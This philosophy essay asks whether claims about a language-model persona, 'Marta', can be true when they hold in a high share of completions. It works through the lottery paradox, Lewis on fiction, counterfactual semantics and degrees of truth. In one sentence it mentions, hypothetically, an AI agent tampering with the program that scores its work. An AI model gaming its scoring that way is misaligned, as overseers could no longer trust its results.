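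An endless list can pass if its claims get safer quickly enough. In one of Bonzio and colleagues' examples, each claim has half the shortfall of the one before. With r at 0.9, the shortfalls are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, and their sum stays below 0.1 however many there are. But we have no reason to expect the thousandth fact about a character to be so much more certain than the first. Bonzio and colleagues also consider credences infinitely close to 1, which would let any finite number of claims pass together, but this doesn't help with a language model, because its probabilities are ordinary numbers.

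A more promising idea is to use the connections between claims. Igor Douven and Jos Uffink, whose result Bonzio and colleagues compare with their own, ask how probable each claim is given that the earlier ones hold. For fifty traits and a threshold of 0.9, it is enough for each of these probabilities to be at least the fiftieth root of 0.9, or about 0.998. This figure is almost the same as before, but it may be easier to reach for a persona, because a model writes each line based on the text so far. A Marta who has been gruff and thrifty for ten pages will probably remain so. Gerhard Schurz gives a matching limit. If no trait is more than 98% likely given the earlier ones, the probability of a conjunction of more than five traits cannot reach 0.9.

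Bonzio and colleagues discuss the preface paradox and leave the lottery aside. Their method cannot help with the ten denials about Marta's birthplace, because exactly one of them is false in every completion, so their shortfalls add up to 1. The total would still be 1 with a thousand towns, or if some towns were more likely than others.

### A threshold that depends on the stakes

Kyburg thought the threshold should depend on what is at stake. If a person will never face odds longer than about 10 to 1, they can treat a claim with a probability above 0.9 as certain, because doing so would not change anything they do. If they might have more to lose, the threshold has to rise. This is sensible advice for people who use personas. Someone playing a text adventure can accept that Marta never puts nuts in her stew if she leaves them out in 95 runs out of 100, but a catering company that uses Marta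 to advise customers with allergies needs a higher threshold.

Kyburg adds that a probability closer to 1 than the level of acceptance has no significance. Suppose someone is only 99% sure that a coin lands heads between 48% and 52% of the time. Such a coin would give twelve heads in a row less than once in 2,500 attempts, but this person should still not bet against twelve heads at a thousand to one, since the coin's rate of heads may be outside that range. Similarly, an engineer who is 99% sure that the supplier hasn't changed the model since the last tests should not promise that Marta will step out of character only once in ten thousand conversations.

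A threshold that moves with the stakes is harmless for belief, because people with different things at stake can reasonably accept different claims. It is awkward for truth, because "Marta never puts nuts in her stew" would be true for the player and not true for the company, even though they agree about what happens in every completion. A defender could hold t fixed and let the stakes decide only which truths people should rely on, but then the stakes would no longer help determine what t should be.

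### Belief and truth

The problem with stakes is part of a more general one. Kyburg, Foley and the others discuss what people may believe, while threshold truth is meant to define what is true. In standard logic, "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true, and many philosophers would say that anyone who denies this has changed the meaning of "and". Lissia makes a similar distinction. She argues that the lottery is a version of the sorites, the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, but stresses that the classical sorites is about truth and the lottery is about rational belief.

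Half of the rule for "and" still holds under threshold truth. If "A and B" passes the test, so do A and B, since each is at least as probable as the two together. The other half fails, because A and B can each pass when "A and B" does not. Kyburg gave up that half mainly because he worried that small chances of being wrong would add up. His reason doesn't carry over to truth, since a claim about Marta that passes the threshold cannot be wrong. The chance that a particular conversation will depart from one of the claims does add up. That gives an engineer good reason to be careful, but it doesn't explain why "A and B" should fail to be true when A and B are both true.

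A defender needs a different argument, and the best available is that claims about Marta were never true outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fiction notes that "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" is true only within the stories, if at all, whereas "many readers pity Anna Karenina" seems true without qualification. *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) treats "in such-and-such fiction" as an operator, a phrase that attaches to one sentence to make another. "In the stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true, although no such person ever lived there.

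Let M(A) stand for "it is true of Marta that A". The ordinary rule for "and" still applies to whole statements of this form, so "M(A) and M(B)" is true exactly when M(A) is true and M(B) is true. The rule also applies within each completion, where Marta is gruff and superstitious exactly when she is gruff and she is superstitious. The defender denies only that M(A) and M(B) together imply M(A and B). Many ordinary expressions, such as "most", work the same way. If most of a ship's crew speak Polish and most of them speak Spanish, it doesn't follow that most of them speak both.

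This reply makes threshold truth coherent, but it does not cover every claim about a persona. Whether an AI agent tampers with the program that scores its work is a fact about a real computer, not just about a story, so the rule for "and" still applies. If it is true that the agent left the program alone on Monday, and true that it did so on Tuesday, then it is true that it did so on both days.

### Lewis on stories that contradict themselves

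Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, provides a precedent for a fictional operator that breaks the rule for "and". Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a single war wound, but put it in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a theory that treated the Holmes stories as one consistent text would make every claim true in them. Lewis instead divides an inconsistent fiction into consistent fragments, works out what is true in each, and considers two ways to combine the results.

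Under the method of intersection, a claim is true in the fiction if it is true in every fragment. The truths are then consistent and closed under conjunction, but they don't include that Watson's wound was in his shoulder or that it was in his leg, even though Conan Doyle wrote both. Lewis had once suggested this method but came to think it gave up too much. Under the method of union, which he preferred by 1983, a claim is true in the fiction if it is true in at least one fragment. It is then true that the wound was in the shoulder and true that it was in the leg, but not true that Watson had wounds in both places. Lewis adds that we can keep both methods and distinguish two senses of truth in an inconsistent story.

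If we treat Marta's completions as fragments, threshold truth requires a claim to hold in a large share of them, which puts it between intersection, which requires all of them, and union, which requires only one. But Lewis gave up closure to keep what the text explicitly states, and Marta's prompt omits her birthplace without contradicting itself about it. We can therefore refuse to call "Marta was not born in Gdańsk" true without giving up anything in the prompt.

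Lewis had a separate treatment for what a story leaves out, and it keeps closure. In his original analysis, we consider the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and select those that differ least from our own (or from the world as the author's community believed it to be). A claim is true in the story if it holds in all the selected worlds. Conan Doyle does not tell us what Holmes's landlady ate every morning. In some of the selected worlds she had eggs on a given day and in others she had kippers, so neither claim is true in the stories. It is true that she had two lungs, because that holds in all of them. And if A and B each hold in all the selected worlds, so does "A and B". On this approach, it is true that Marta comes from one of the ten towns, but no claim that she does or does not come from a particular town is true.

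This is a serious difficulty for the parallel, and it does not depend on an abandoned theory. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* surveys the standard objections to Lewis's account and argues that the account can resist them if it is developed as Lewis proposed in another postscript, where the storyteller and the audience play a game of make-believe.

Union and threshold truth also differ in which conjunctions fail. Under union, the conjunction of two true claims fails only when no single fragment contains both. "Marta was born in neither Gdańsk nor Trieste" holds in eight completions out of ten, so it would be true under union but not at a threshold of 0.9. Union would also make it true that she was born in Gdańsk, that she was born in each of the other nine towns, and that she is an admiral, because each of these claims holds in at least one completion.

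Lewis's method does suit a persona that contradicts itself. Suppose that in one long conversation, Marta mentions a childhood in Gdańsk on Monday and a childhood in Trieste on Friday. Lewis suggests dividing a story at its natural breaks. He thinks Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* changes its conception of time travel partway through, and that the book without its final chapters might serve as a consistent fragment. We could divide Marta's conversation by days. It would then be true that she grew up in Gdańsk and true that she grew up in Trieste, but not true that she grew up in both. These claims are true because they are in the text. They would still be true if the model produced such a conversation only once in a million runs, so the example does not support a probability threshold.

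Lewis's approach has critics even for contradictory stories. In Graham Priest's short story "Sylvan's Box", a box is empty and also has a figurine inside it. A reader who separates the two claims misses the point of the story, because Priest seems to want us to accept their conjunction. Badura and Berto revise Lewis's theory by adding impossible worlds, in which a contradiction can hold.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2022), in *Elusive Fictional Truth*, offer an idea closer to Marta's case. They argue that some things are true in a fiction by default, and can stop being true when someone draws attention to a possibility that people had been ignoring. Marta's ability to gut a fish could be a default truth. Perhaps it is even true by default that she doesn't come from Gdańsk, as long as nobody has thought of Gdańsk. Once a user lists the ten ports, we can't ignore any of them, and none of the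 denials holds by default any longer. That would explain why the denials sound so odd side by side. It would not justify giving up closure, because Bourne and Caddick Bourne model their proposal on Lewis's theory of knowledge, in which a person who knows A and knows B can still put them together as long as the context doesn't change.

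## Reading persona claims as claims about what it would say if asked

Much of what Marta's prompt leaves open gets an answer only when a user asks about it. We could therefore read "Marta was not born in Gdańsk" as short for "if someone asked Marta whether she was born in Gdańsk, she would say no". People describe dispositions similarly when they call a glass fragile although nobody has dropped it. On this reading, the ten denials about her birthplace no longer conflict, because each has an "if" clause about a different question.

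Some claims can't be read this way. If the prompt made Marta a smuggler who lies about it, she would be a smuggler even though she would deny it if asked.

The original problem also comes back when the question is open-ended. "If someone asked Marta where she was born, she would not say Gdańsk" has the same "if" clause as nine similar claims about the other towns, and each of the ten has a probability of 0.9. Whether all ten can be true depends on what makes such a conditional true. Philosophers call these conditionals counterfactuals, because the "if" clause usually describes something that did not happen. They have mostly had plates, matches and lotteries in mind, so applying their theories to Marta extends that work.

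### Truth as high conditional chance

Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, proposes that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when the conditional chance of B given A is very high. Chance here means an objective probability, such as the probability of radioactive decay in physics, rather than anyone's credence. He thinks "if the match were struck, it would light" means almost the same as "if the match were struck, it would be very likely to light", so a few possible exceptions do not make it false.

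Language models suit this theory well. Once we fix the prompt, the settings and the wording of the question, the conditional chance of an answer is the model's probability of giving it in the context that now includes the question. (Computers usually draw tokens with a deterministic procedure that imitates chance, so the word applies a little loosely.)

Leitgeb makes "very high" precise in two ways:

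- Truth proper requires a conditional chance of exactly 1. He also permits a looser reading, "close to 1", as long as "close" stays vague.
- Approximate truth to degree 1 − α requires a conditional chance of at least 1 − α, where α is a fixed number below one half.

The choice matters for a rule called agglomeration, which is closure under conjunction applied to what follows the "if" clause. The rule lets us infer "if A, then B and C" from "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". It preserves truth proper, since if B and C each have chance 1 given A, so does their conjunction. It does not always preserve approximate truth, because if B and C each fail with chance α given A, their conjunction may fail with chance 2α. This does not trouble Leitgeb. Two scientific hypotheses that are each accurate to within α can together yield a prediction that is accurate only to within 2α, and scientists still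 call the hypotheses approximately true.

For claims about what Marta would say, threshold truth is the same as approximate truth with 1 − α = t. Truth proper is too strict a standard for these claims, since even "if someone asked what she does, she would say she is a cook" has a chance slightly below 1.

### The argument from chance against "would"

Philosophers disagree about whether any chance short of 1 is enough to make a counterfactual true. In 2005 John Hawthorne (not the Hawthorne who wrote with Bovens) raised a problem about a dropped plate. *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity* (Williams 2007) sets it out in detail. According to quantum mechanics, a dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways. So if I had dropped the plate, it might have flown off sideways. But then it seems wrong to say that it would have fallen to the floor. The same argument applies to nearly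 every ordinary counterfactual, so if it is sound, nearly all of them are false.

The standard theory of counterfactuals, which David Lewis helped to develop, does not easily avoid this problem. Lewis held that "if A, then B" is true when B holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. To keep it true that a dropped plate would fall to the floor, he suggested that a remarkable and improbable coincidence makes a world more distant. Hawthorne replied with the example of a monkey whose brain state gives it a 20% chance of producing a readable dissertation if it started typing. Each exact way of typing a dissertation is remarkable and very improbable, so all the worlds where the monkey types one are distant. Lewis's theory then implies that the monkey would type junk, despite the 20% chance that it wouldn't. Williams considers defining "remarkable" as what a fully informed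 observer would find surprising, but notes that this explains counterfactuals using other counterfactuals, and so prefers a revised account based on how typical an outcome is.

Hájek accepts the conclusion that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities* (Hájek, 2014) uses the argument against Leitgeb. "If the match were struck, it would light, but it might not" sounds contradictory, while "If the match were struck, it would very probably light, but it might not" sounds fine. If "would" and "would very probably" meant nearly the same thing, both sentences should sound contradictory.

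Hájek also objects that on Leitgeb's account a conditional can be true even when its "if" clause is true and its other clause is false. Suppose a doctor tells your father that he would survive if he took a certain pill, and he takes it and dies. You would have a better case in court than if the doctor had said he would "very probably" survive. Or suppose that when users ask Marta where she was born, the model has her say "Gdańsk" nineteen times in twenty. With the threshold t at 0.9, it is true on Leitgeb's account that she would say Gdańsk if asked, even when a user asks and she says Porto. So modus ponens fails here for ordinary "would" conditionals as well as for the logician's "if" in Lissia's version of the lottery.

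Leitgeb defends this failure of modus ponens in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B* (2012), arguing that a theory that allows exceptions should allow the actual outcome to be one of them. For readers who want to keep modus ponens, he adds the requirement that every possible world assign itself a positive chance. This works if truth requires a conditional chance of 1, because any exception with a positive chance brings the conditional chance below 1. It doesn't help with a threshold of 0.9, because the Porto completion already has a positive chance and the conditional still meets the threshold. A defender of threshold truth can repeat that the rule describes Marta as the prompt specifies her, but then a user who wanted to know what Marta would say learns only what she usually says.

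Hájek also rejects calling the conditional "approximately true". It is approximately true that light travels at 300,000 kilometres a second, because its actual speed is close to that. But a coin with a 0.99 chance of heads may still land tails, and that outcome is not close to heads. Likewise, if Marta says Porto, her answer is not close to Gdańsk.

Another of his objections is that many counterfactuals have no definite conditional chance. If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, he might have missed, joined the Secret Service or never existed, and it is hard to believe that physics determines a chance covering all these possibilities. Whether the objection applies to Marta depends on the conditional. "If someone asked where she was born" only adds a question to the context, and although different wordings may give different chances, we can pick one. "If Marta had grown up inland, she would have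 become a baker" would need a different prompt, and we have no basis for choosing one.

Leitgeb argues that agglomeration still holds on the looser reading of truth proper, where the chance only has to be "close to 1", as long as "close" is vague. Hájek answers with a lottery of 1,000,001 tickets that nobody ever plays. If it were played, each ticket would have a chance of more than 0.999999 of losing, which is surely close to 1, so by agglomeration all of them would lose. Leitgeb replies that perhaps none of these conditionals is true, and that lotteries with exact odds are not ordinary cases, because the chances of everyday events may themselves be vague. Even if this reply works for plates, it doesn't work for Marta, because her model computes exact probabilities, which makes her birthplace much more like a lottery than a plate. Anyone who wants a threshold below 1 for her has to use approximate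 truth and give up agglomeration.

### A paradox that never uses the rule for "and"

Leitgeb (2014), in *A Lottery Paradox for Counterfactuals Without Agglomeration*, shows that the problem remains even then. In his story, the host of a weekly television lottery has a car accident on the way to the studio, and the show does not take place. It seems true that if the host had reached the studio, there would have been a lottery. There was a small chance that something else, such as a broken machine, would have stopped it. But with a million tickets, that chance was at least as large as the chance of any particular ticket winning.

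Suppose a user asks Marta where she was born, and she either names one of 1,000 towns, with a chance of 0.00099 each, or declines to answer, with a chance of 0.01. The chance that she names some town is therefore 0.99.

The paradox depends on a rule called rational monotonicity, which tells us when we may add a condition to an "if" clause:

From "if A, then C", and the fact that "if A, then not B" is not true, infer "if A and B, then C".

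Suppose Marta would name a town if someone asked, and it is not true that she would avoid answering in rhyme. The rule then lets us conclude that if someone asked and she answered in rhyme, she would name a town. This seems reasonable, because when we said she would name a town, we left open that she might rhyme. In Lewis's theory the rule always holds. If she names a town in all the closest worlds where someone asks, and rhymes in some of them, then the ones where she rhymes are the closest worlds where someone asks and she rhymes, and she names a town in all of those.

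Leitgeb's argument, applied to Marta, goes as follows.

1. If someone asked, she would name a town. The chance is 0.99, so this looks as safe as most things we say about her.
2. For at least one town, say Gdańsk, it is not true that she would not name it if someone asked. She has to name some town or decline, and nothing rules out Gdańsk.
3. So it is not true that, if someone asked, she would neither name Gdańsk nor decline. If that were true, it would also be true that she would not name Gdańsk, which contradicts step 2.
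4. Rational monotonicity applies to steps 1 and 3, with "she names Gdańsk or declines" as the added condition. The result is that if someone asked, and she named Gdańsk or declined, she would name a town.
5. Given that condition, she names a town only if she names Gdańsk. The conditional chance is 0.00099/(0.00099 + 0.01), or about 0.09.

Leitgeb's only assumption about how truth and chance are related is that a true conditional has a chance above one half, so a conditional with a chance of 0.09 cannot be true. He does not assume the converse, that a high chance makes a conditional true, whereas Kyburg's paradox relies on the assumption that a high chance is enough for belief. He also never joins two claims with "and" after the same "if" clause.

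Defenders of threshold truth will probably object to step 2. With t at 0.9, "if someone asked, she would not name Gdańsk" has a chance of 0.99901 and is true, as are the denials for the other 999 towns. "She would neither name Gdańsk nor decline" is also true, with a chance of 0.98901, so step 3 fails and we cannot apply the rule. But with t at 0.99, we can skip step 2. The chance that she would name a town just reaches the threshold, and 0.98901 falls below it, so steps 1 and 3 both follow from the probabilities.

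This isn't an accident of where the threshold falls. Suppose each of the original ten towns has a chance of 0.095, and Marta declines in the remaining 5% of completions. With t at 0.9, "she would name a town" has a chance of 0.95, so it is true. "She would neither name Gdańsk nor decline" has a chance of 0.855, so it is not true. The rule then implies that if she named Gdańsk or declined, she would name a town, but this has a chance of 0.095/0.145, or about 0.66, which is below the threshold.

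So anyone who keeps a threshold below 1 for these conditionals must give up rational monotonicity as well as the rule for "and", and that affects ordinary uses of test results. Suppose Marta names a town in 95% of completions and answers in rhyme in 12%, and that every answer that names no town rhymes. She then names a town in only 7 of every 12 rhyming answers, or 58%. An engineer who has established that she would name a town cannot assume that she would do so when she rhymes, even though rhyming is common enough that "she would not rhyme" falls below the threshold.

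Some weaker rules still hold in Leitgeb's logic of approximate truth. One is that if C would follow A, then C would follow "A and B" or it would follow "A and not B". The chance of C given A is a weighted average of its chances in those two cases, so if the average meets the threshold, at least one of them does too. In the example, Marta always names a town when she doesn't rhyme. But the principle does not tell the engineer in which of the two cases the claim holds.

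Leitgeb considers dropping rational monotonicity, a rule that Ernest Adams's logic of conditionals does without. He replies that even if the rule does not hold in general, the one step his argument needs might still hold in the story about the host. This reply is weaker against threshold truth, because we can calculate the probability of the conclusion and see that the step fails. We could also block the argument by denying that there would have been a lottery, but Leitgeb objects that this would put most ordinary counterfactuals in doubt. Dorothy Edgington's view that such conditionals have no truth values would block it too, but he thinks they are too similar to claims about dispositions, such as fragility, for us to give up their truth so easily.

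### Changing what counts as a proposition

Leitgeb's own solution is that the context of a conversation limits which propositions are available. ("Context" here means the interests of the people talking, not the text given to a model.) People who wonder whether the lottery would have taken place are not thinking about individual tickets, so their context does not include the proposition that ticket 17 would have won. He compares this with probability theory, where mathematicians first choose a collection of events and assign probabilities only to those.

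Each context also ranks the available possibilities by closeness, as in Lewis's theory, but each possibility must have a greater chance than all those ranked further away combined. This guarantees that every true conditional has a chance above one half. Within any one context, the usual logic holds, including agglomeration and rational monotonicity.

In a coarse context with only two possible responses, naming a town (0.99) can rank closer than declining (0.01), so it is true that Marta would name a town. A fine context lists all 1,000 towns separately. No single town can now rank closer than declining, since each has a probability of only 0.00099. Declining cannot rank closer than the towns either, because their probabilities add up to 0.99. All 1,001 possibilities therefore tie as closest, and since declining is one of them, it is false that she would name a town. If we extend the idea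 to contexts that single out Gdańsk, we get the following verdicts.

| How the context divides her responses | "She would name a town" | "She would not name Gdańsk" |
|---|---|---|
| Names a town, or declines | True | Not available |
| Names town 1, or town 2, and so on to town 1,000, or declines | False | False |
| Names Gdańsk, names another town, or declines | True | True |
| Names Gdańsk, or gives any other response | Not available | True |

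In the third row, the other 999 towns together have a chance of 0.98901, so they can rank closer than both Gdańsk and declining, and both claims are true. The paradox arises only in a context where "she would name a town" is true and "she would not name Gdańsk" is false. Gdańsk would have to rank closer than declining in that context, but declining is about ten times as likely as Gdańsk, so no such context exists with these chances. The solution also explains why each denial about Marta's birthplace sounds right alone but wrong in a list. A question about Gdańsk produces a context like the one in the last row, while the full list produces the one in the second row, where every denial is false.

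Leitgeb admits that his solution has a drawback, which is that we cannot freely carry a conclusion from one context into another. For a persona this drawback seems serious. The model is the same in every row of the table, yet "she would name a town" goes from true to false because someone has started to sort the answers by town. If an investigator sorted them even more finely, by exact wording, the claim would be true only if some single wording that names a town had a chance above 0.01, the total chance of declining. If the replies are long and varied, there may be no such wording, however reliably Marta names a town.

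### Unsettled rather than false

Kocurek's later paper *Does Chance Undermine Would?* replies to the argument from chance while keeping the usual logic and without limiting which propositions are available. It divides the argument into two principles. One is that "if A, then B would happen" and "if A, then B could fail to happen" cannot both be true. The other is that if B would have some chance of happening, then it could happen. Together they seem to imply that a "would" claim is false whenever there would be any chance of failure.

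Kocurek denies that they imply this, and compares counterfactuals with claims about the future. If a coin has some chance of landing tails, it is not yet settled that it will land heads, but "it will land heads" may still turn out to be true. A claim is settled when its chance is 1, and a good argument can preserve either truth or settled truth. On Kocurek's account, the two principles hold only in the sense that concerns settled truth, so they show that most "would" claims are unsettled, not that those claims are false.

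This view does not support threshold truth, because it denies that a high chance makes a conditional true. Kocurek rejects threshold truth for conditionals because it conflicts with agglomeration. "If someone asked, Marta would say Gdańsk" is unsettled when the chance of that answer is 0.95, just as it is when the chance is 0.1.

The two cases also differ in an obvious way, which Hájek has pointed out and Kocurek accepts. A future toss will settle whether a coin lands heads, but if nobody ever tosses the coin, nothing settles how it would have landed. We can return to the same prompt and ask Marta, but if she says Gdańsk in that run and Porto in the next, neither answer settles what she would have said in a conversation that never took place.

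## Making truth about a persona a matter of degree

A probability threshold sorts claims into true and not true, and the contradictions appear when we combine the claims it counts as true. We could avoid them by treating each claim's probability as its degree of truth. "Marta was not born in Gdańsk" would then be true to degree 0.9 and "Marta is a cook" to a degree just short of 1, and no cut-off would divide the true claims from the rest.

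Philosophers developed degrees of truth mainly to deal with vague words. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, describes a version of the sorites puzzle with a line of 4,000 men. The first is seven feet tall, and each man after him is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the one before. If one man is tall, surely the next is too, but repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a man under four feet is tall. If truth comes in degrees, each step can be very nearly true even though the conclusion is false. Dorothy Edgington compares this puzzle with the lottery and preface paradoxes.

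There are two theories of degrees of truth. Many-valued logic computes the degree of a compound claim from the degrees of its parts. The other theory defines the degree of any claim, simple or compound, as the share of possibilities in which it is true.

### Computing "and" from the parts

In a many-valued logic, each simple claim has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If A has degree a, then "not A" usually has degree 1 − a, and "A or B" usually has the higher of the two degrees. Logicians have several rules for "A and B".

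| Rule for "A and B" | Two claims at 0.9 | Ten claims at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum: the lower of a and b | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product: a × b | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz's rule: max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.8 | 0 |

The minimum is the most common choice. Each rule gives the right joint probability in one special case: the minimum when the claims all fail in the same completions, the product when the claims are independent, and Łukasiewicz's rule when no two claims ever fail together.

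Suppose we keep a threshold and call a claim true when its degree is at least t. Under the minimum rule, truth is closed under conjunction, because if a and b are both at least t, so is the lower of them. Truth isn't closed under conjunction with the product rule or Łukasiewicz's rule. If two claims each have degree t, their conjunction has degree t² under the product rule and 2t − 1 under Łukasiewicz's, and both are below t whenever t is below 1.

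The minimum is the only rule that preserves closure wherever we put the threshold, at least for claims that are more than half true. Let A and B be two such claims, where A is the less true and has degree a, and set the threshold t equal to a. Both claims pass, so closure requires "A and B" to have a degree of at least a. If a conjunction can't be truer than any of its parts, its degree must be exactly a, which is the minimum of the two.

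But the minimum gives an absurd result for Marta's birthplace. Every completion names one of the ten towns, yet "Marta was born in none of the ten towns" has degree 0.9, because each of the ten denials does. "Marta was born in one of the ten towns" has degree only 0.1, because "or" takes the highest degree among its parts.

The rule avoids Kyburg's contradiction, since one of the eleven claims that produced it no longer passes. With the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and 1 − a for "not", claims with degrees above one half can never contradict each other. If we round the degree of each simple claim to 1 or 0 and apply ordinary logic, every compound claim with a degree above one half comes out true. For Marta, rounding makes "born in Gdańsk" and the claims for the other nine towns false. The resulting story is consistent, but in it Marta was born in none of the towns the model ever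 gives as her birthplace.

### Fine's argument about connected claims

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, explains the problem with the example of a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. But "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite, because it just repeats an indefinite claim. Both conjunctions have indefinite parts, so no rule based only on the status of the parts can give the right result for both.

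Fine calls such links between indefinite claims penumbral connections. He extends the argument to theories with any number of degrees, provided the theory makes a conjunction of indefinite claims indefinite. If the blob is also borderline small, "pink and small" is indefinite, whereas "pink and red" is false, because we could make the words precise in a way that makes the blob clearly pink and clearly small, but not in a way that makes it clearly pink and clearly red.

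In a simpler version of Marta's case, suppose the model has her say "Gdańsk" in half of all completions and "Trieste" in the other half, and let A be "Marta was born in Gdańsk". Then A and "not A" both have degree 0.5, so a rule that uses only these degrees must give "A and A" the same degree as "A and not A".

| | "A and A" | "A and not A" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of completions | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
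| Product | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz's rule | 0 | 0 |

No many-valued rule for "and" can reproduce sampling probabilities in general, because any such rule would have to give the same answer in both columns.

Defenders of many-valued logic can reply to Fine's argument about the blob that people's judgments about borderline cases are unsteady, and that "pink and red" may be half true of a blob between the two colors. They can't give this reply about Marta's birthplace, because anyone can read the completions and see that none of them has her born in both towns.

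### Truth as a share of completions

Hans Kamp, David Lewis and Edgington each developed a version of the second theory, which respects these connections. In *Two Theories about Adjectives*, Kamp (1975) begins with a partial model, in which a word like "heavy" clearly applies to some things, clearly fails to apply to others, and is undecided for the rest. He then puts a probability measure on the ways of deciding all the undecided cases. Roughly, the degree of truth of "this stone is heavy" is the total probability of the ways on which the stone counts as heavy. Kamp also calls these ways completions, though they complete the meaning of a word rather than a text.

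Completions, the ways of deciding borderline cases, have to respect how things compare. Kennedy (2006) explains in *Partial Models, Supervaluation and Degrees of Truth* that if one stone is heavier than another, no completion makes "heavy" true of the lighter one and false of the heavier one. "The lighter stone is heavy and the heavier one isn't" therefore has degree 0, whereas the minimum rule would make it about half true if both stones were in the middle of the borderline cases.

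Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, generalizes the theory to possibilities other than ways of sharpening words. In one of his examples, the possibilities are future histories of the world, and the measure is objective chance. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time is then "more determinate" to land heads than a fair coin, even though neither outcome is settled. Marta's situation is similar. If we replace the histories with her completions, and chance with the model's probabilities, the degree of truth of A is P(A).

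The ten denials together then have degree 0, and "Marta was born in one of the ten towns" has degree 1. Every classical tautology has degree 1 and every contradiction has degree 0, whatever the degrees of the simple claims.

Edgington calls her degrees verities, and defines them as degrees of closeness to clear truth. To work out the verity of a conjunction, she uses conditional verity, the value B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true:

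v(A and B) = v(A) × v(B given A)

Keefe gives the example of two borderline tall men, Tim and Tek, with Tim slightly taller. If we decide to call Tek tall, we have to call Tim tall too, so the verity of "Tim is tall" given "Tek is tall" is 1, and "both are tall" has the same verity as "Tek is tall". For Marta, "not born in Gdańsk" has verity 0.9. If we count it as true, nine towns remain, and "not born in Trieste" then has verity 8/9. Multiplying the two verities gives 0.8, the share of completions in which she comes from neither town.

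### Edgington's rule for valid arguments

Anyone who reasons with degrees needs to know how far the conclusion of an argument can fall below its premises. Edgington's rule, based on a result that Ernest Adams proved for probability, is that a valid argument's conclusion falls short of full truth by no more than its premises' shortfalls added together:

1 − v(conclusion) ≤ Σ (1 − v(premise)), over all the premises.

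This extends the lower limit on conjunctions to all valid arguments. The same reasoning applies, because the conclusion can be false only where at least one premise is false.

The rule lets us infer from three denials about Marta's birthplace that she was born in none of those three towns, and it guarantees this conclusion a verity of at least 0.7. With all ten denials, the shortfalls add up to 1. The inference to "born in none of the ten towns" is still valid, but the rule guarantees it only a verity of at least 0, and its actual verity is 0. So Edgington can keep the rule for "and" as a valid form of argument and explain why it seems harmless with two premises but fails badly with ten.

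*Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (Buntine, 1991) shows why it matters to keep the numbers when reasoning from uncertain premises. The paper is about belief, but the same arithmetic applies to degrees of truth. In one of its two logics, every uncertain conclusion has a limit on its error, found by adding the errors of its premises. In a lottery with a million players, each premise that a particular player will lose has an error of one in a million. The conclusion that nobody will win can then have an error of up to 1, so the premises give no assurance that it is true. The other logic drops the numbers and records only that each error is small. It counts a million small errors together as another small error, so it still allows the paradoxical conclusion that nobody will win.

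Many-valued logicians have no agreed rule comparable to Edgington's. On one popular definition, an argument is valid if its conclusion can never be less true than its least true premise. Keefe points out that modus ponens then fails. If A has degree 0.5 and B has degree 0.2, a common rule for "if" gives "if A, then B" degree 0.7, so the conclusion B is less true than either premise. (Edgington's rule allows this, because the premises fall short of full truth by 0.5 and 0.3, so the conclusion can be as low as 0.2.) A second definition requires only that wholly true premises lead to a wholly true conclusion. This keeps modus ponens but does not limit how false the conclusion can be when the premises have degree 0.9. Nicholas Smith (not the Smith who generalised the lottery paradox to infinite spaces) requires that premises above 0.5 never lead to a conclusion below 0.5. Keefe objects that premises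 that are very nearly true could then lead to a conclusion that is barely half true.

The second theory has a complication when claims can mention degrees. Williams shows that if B follows from A whenever B cannot be less true than A, then two claims can each follow from A although their conjunction does not. Take the premise "Marta was born in Gdańsk, and it is exactly half true that she was". If she was born there in half of the completions, the premise has degree 0.5, and otherwise it has degree 0. "Marta was born in Gdańsk" is therefore never less true than the premise, and neither is "Marta was not born in Gdańsk". Both claims follow from the premise, but their conjunction does not, because it always has degree 0. Edgington's rule accounts for this because the argument for the conjunction uses the premise twice, so the rule counts the premise's shortfall from degree 1 twice. Williams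 does not think the failure does much harm to ordinary reasoning, and when claims cannot mention degrees, the single-premise logic agrees with classical logic.

### A degree of truth or a chance of truth?

The main objection to applying this theory to Marta is that her birthplace does not seem to be a matter of degree. Each completion that mentions it makes "Marta was not born in Gdańsk" either wholly true or wholly false, and nine completions in ten make it wholly true. That proportion looks like the sentence's chance of being true, as with Hájek's coin, rather than its degree of truth.

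"Marta is shy" is different, because we may read every word of a completion and still not know whether to call her shy. Suppose she jokes with the crew all day but goes quiet and looks at her boots whenever an officer comes into the galley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again would not help, and running the model again would not settle whether the Marta in this completion is shy.

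Fine's account of vagueness supports the distinction. He describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning, and says that we can close the gaps it leaves by deciding what our words mean. We could decide that anyone who falls silent in front of officers counts as shy, which would settle the borderline completion. But the words "born in Gdańsk" are already clear enough, so no decision about them would tell us where Marta comes from. The prompt's author would have to supply that missing fact.

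Smith's remarks on betting suggest a practical test. He holds that nobody should bet on a borderline claim, because nothing will decide the bet. A bet that Marta will not say "Gdańsk" is sensible, because her next answer to the question will decide it, but nothing would settle a bet on whether she is shy in the completion just described.

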